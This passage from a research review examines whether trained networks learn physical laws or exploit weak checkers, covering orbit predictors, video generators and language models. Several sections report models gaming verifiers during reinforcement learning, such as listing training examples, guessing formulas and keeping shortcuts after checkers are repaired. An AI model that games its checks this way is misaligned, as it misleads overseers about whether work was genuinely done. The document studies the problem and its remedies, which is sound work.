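There was only one run of each kind, so the timing could easily differ in a repeat. But a gap that large is hard to explain by chance, and it appeared only with the weaker checker. Longer training may have had a similar effect on a larger model. Olmo 3 32B produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, produced 13 and solved fewer puzzles properly (38.5% compared with 45%).

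Renaming also has a loophole, because it doesn't change the attributes. A model could answer that a train goes east if it has a short red car with two wheels, or a long blue car with a roof, and so on through every eastbound train. This answer still lists the examples, but it passes after renaming. The second model's near-zero gap therefore shows that it didn't rely on names, not that all its rules were general. To catch a list of descriptions, the checker would have to apply the answer to trains that weren't in the puzzle.

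In physics, the simplest renaming replaces a ball with a crate of the same mass. *IsoSci* (2026) goes further and pairs problems from different sciences that need the same reasoning. The decay of a radioactive sample and the clearance of a drug from the blood would be such a pair. A failure on one of these pairs is harder to interpret than a failure after renaming, because a model that solves only one problem may lack a fact about the other field.

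### An orbit predictor that doesn't use gravity

The most developed tests of whether a network has learned a physical law come from work on networks trained to predict examples, with no constraint reward. They show how a network can predict well without learning the expected law, but not how often physical-constraint rewards lead to the same failure.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. The team then asked whether it did this by using Newtonian mechanics.

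The inductive bias probe tests how a network generalises from a little new data. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team made 100 small datasets in which the answer depended only on this state, trained the network further on each one, and compared its predictions for other orbits. A network that relies on the state should give similar predictions for orbits in similar states, whichever dataset it was trained on. The network they tested often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

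The team also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of the formulas, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't involve distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it analysed a model that had been given the true state.

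A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Researchers took networks trained to predict the next move and had them reconstruct the board. Many of the reconstructed boards were wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training had scored only the next move, so it did little to make the networks distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. This is very close to learning the test instead of the rule, even though nobody had designed a reward.

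### Which law did it learn?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code, so the network first had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the reliable distances it needed to calculate gravity.

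Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up. They then used linear probes, which try to read a quantity from a network's internal activity with a weighted sum. The results depended on how many past positions the network could see. In the table, 1 means the probe recovers the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range prediction |
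|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

When given a long history, the network apparently fits an ellipse and continues along it. Planets do follow ellipses, as Kepler discovered before Newton explained why. A network may therefore learn a correct rule that is narrower than the one its designers had in mind, so asking whether it learned the rule or only the test can be too simple. Newton's law would still work if a second star passed nearby, but an ellipse would not. Within the training range, though, the narrower rule predicted better, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing the less general law.

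The force result is also less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees only two positions almost has to compute something like the acceleration to predict the next one accurately. Vafa and colleagues point out that several quantities may be readable from the same network, so a probe can't show which one the network uses. Even if a probe finds force inside a network, the network may not apply it to a new problem.

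### Video models and the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on up to 3 million simulated clips of simple motion, then tested them inside and outside the training range. For balls moving at constant speed, the velocity error was 0.012 inside the range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside it, the error was 0.427, and neither larger models nor more clips of the same kind reduced it reliably.

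The generators seemed to imitate similar training clips. In one experiment, the training clips showed balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and mirrored copies showed them moving the other way. When given a slower ball moving right, the generator sometimes made it turn round and move left. In another experiment, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square. It followed colour rather than shape in all 1,400 tests.

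Which training ball counts as "nearest" must depend on how the first three frames look. In velocity, a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer to a training ball moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. But a slow ball moves so little in three frames that its direction may be hard to see.

Newer results are more encouraging. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, took six video generators already trained on large amounts of ordinary video and trained them further on 5,206 clips of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling, with no physics reward or penalty. To check that the generators weren't replaying training clips, the team halved, replaced or stopped the shaking midway through a video. The best generator, Wan, followed 60 of the 63 changes accurately, and four others followed 53 to 63. The sixth, SANA, followed only 27.

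The team also looked for an effect that was barely present in the training clips. A real pendulum takes longer to swing when it swings wider, about 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared movement in training. Given two seconds of a real swing, five of the six generators reproduced the effect, with median recoveries ranging from 60% to 132%. The generators still produced most of the effect when the team replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing whose period didn't depend on its width, so they weren't just copying the period from the input.

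The same generators did much worse when given only a single frame. Hunyuan left a lamp hanging motionless in mid-air in all 40 releases from 60 degrees, but it swung the lamp correctly when given two seconds of earlier motion. If it had been tested only on single frames, Hunyuan would have seemed not to have learned about gravity at all. It failed because it couldn't infer from one picture that the lamp was at rest and about to fall.

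Changing a physical constant can also mislead. Each generator received the pendulum's length as a number and could also see it in the picture. Changing the number should have altered the period by 17%, but the period Wan generated changed by only about 0.3%, because Wan was taking the length from the picture. A designer who changed only the number would have wrongly concluded that Wan couldn't adapt to a new length.

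Li and colleagues also trained two small networks on the same clips from scratch, as Kang's team had done:

| Result | Wan | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar kinds of clip (Wan = 1) | 1 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Period moved beyond the training range for new lengths | 36 of 36 | 14–18 of 36 |
| Scene with three hanging objects | Kept all three | Merged them into one |

The networks trained from scratch were about twice as accurate on familiar clips and much worse on new ones, so accuracy on familiar cases is a poor way to decide which system has learned a law. Training from scratch probably also explains much of the disagreement with Kang and colleagues, whose generators had never seen ordinary video.

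The success has limits. In a related test with a block that rocks and hits the floor, rotation speed dropped at each impact by only 31% of the correct amount. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, reports lower scores when a model has to apply one law to the result of another. Scores were also lower on real scenes than on simulated ones that obeyed the same laws. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce laws as hard constraints. That's fair, but a generator can follow a law closely in new situations even if nothing guarantees that it always will.

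### Right answers by the wrong method

For language models, a designer can also read the model's written reasoning. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions in which a model replaces the essential step of a science problem with guessing, searching or a formula from memory. In physics, 66% of these shortcuts were guessed formulas. For example, a model can guess from the units that a pendulum's period is proportional to √(L/g) and then fit the constant to a known case, and the resulting formula would pass a unit check.

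A panel of language models judged the solutions and found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Across eleven models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct involved a shortcut.

These figures are rougher than they look. When experts labelled 300 solutions, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts they had found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound. Ren and colleagues call their percentages lower bounds because the panel missed more than it wrongly flagged. But that depends on how common shortcuts are. If the true rate were 10%, a panel with these error rates would flag

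0.61 × 10% + 0.17 × 90% = 21%

and it would overcount whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The panel flagged very few easy solutions, so its false-alarm rate clearly varies, but the lower figures could be too high.

The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. In the paper's main example, a model was given the product of six consecutive primes and had to find them. It searched near the product's sixth root until it found six that matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but it differs from guessing a formula. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proved the answer even though the model avoided the intended method.

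The team then told three of the strongest models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer:

| Result | Standard instruction | Strictest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions flagged as shortcuts | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Correct answers | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Correct answers without a shortcut | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

Most of the lost score had depended on shortcuts, and the models seldom replaced them with proper solutions. In physics, however, only about 5% of these models' correct answers had used a shortcut. The strictest instruction there mainly lowered the share of properly solved problems, from 26.7% to 20.9%. The study shows that answer checks miss shortcuts, but it doesn't trace the shortcuts to any training reward, so it doesn't show that such checks caused them.

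### Would a broad enough test force the rule?

Agents arguably learn shortcuts because their tests are narrow. If a test has only two trains, a list of trains and their directions is as short as the rule. With a thousand trains, the list needs a thousand entries, and no such list works for trains the model hasn't seen. If a test is varied enough, the rule should be the easiest way to pass.

Some of the evidence supports this. Kang and colleagues trained generators on scenes that combined four of eight kinds of object, then had people judge scenes with new combinations. With 6 combinations in training, 67% of the new scenes looked physically wrong. That fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. The number of clips also rose tenfold, but errors on familiar combinations stayed at 2% or 3%, so variety probably explains most of the improvement. The success of generators that had first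 trained on ordinary video also suggests that variety helps.

But varied test cases mainly expose shortcuts that depend on particular cases. A motionless ball has a constant acceleration of zero, so it passes a check for constant acceleration from any height and on any planet. Adding more clips won't expose this shortcut if the same incomplete check scores all of them. The designer has to add a different check, such as whether the ball reaches the ground.

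The agent also has to be able to find the rule. At high effort, 59 of GPT-5-mini's 83 shortcuts were in the hardest tier, where it often couldn't find a real rule. A stricter checker would have given those answers no reward, and an agent in training might then have had little to learn from.

The same distinction helps interpret gains outside the training range. The gains by Le and colleagues' video generator are evidence against copying, but not against a general habit of showing less motion. The transfer to unseen differential equations is stronger evidence, because a field of zeros would have failed on those equations.

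Values that fall between training values are also a weak test of whether an agent has learned the rule. In Kang and colleagues' collision experiments, errors stayed small for speeds that were missing from training but surrounded by training examples, and became large only outside that region.

### After the checker is repaired

Repairing a checker stops it from rewarding a shortcut, but the agent may keep using the shortcut. The models that listed trains by name did so in an evaluation, where they could not earn a reward.

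Further training should remove the habit faster when the model still produces more honest, correct answers, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer fails. If 10% of answers are honest and correct, most groups of eight contain at least one. At 1%, only 8% of groups do, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% do. Further training should therefore work fairly well on a model like Helff and colleagues' Olmo, whose score after renaming had levelled off but not collapsed. For a model that now guesses almost every time, going back to a version saved before the shortcut spread would probably be quicker.

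There is little direct evidence on this. Helff and colleagues used the better checker from the start of a run, which shows that it can prevent the shortcut but not that it can remove the shortcut once an agent has learned it. They could test that by switching to the better checker at step 500 and continuing to train.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a related remedy that leaves the faulty checker in place. Someone audits a sample of the accepted answers, and training uses the results to correct each update. The paper proves that this makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, as long as the correction outweighs the effect of the faulty reward. In an experiment with a language model, the correction reversed a decline in correctness.

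Shortcuts can also come back. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of three model families on the same problems. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell steadily in the GPT and Gemini families. In Claude Opus, it fell from 50% to 20% over three versions, then rose to 35% in the next. A model that passes these tests therefore needs retesting after further training.
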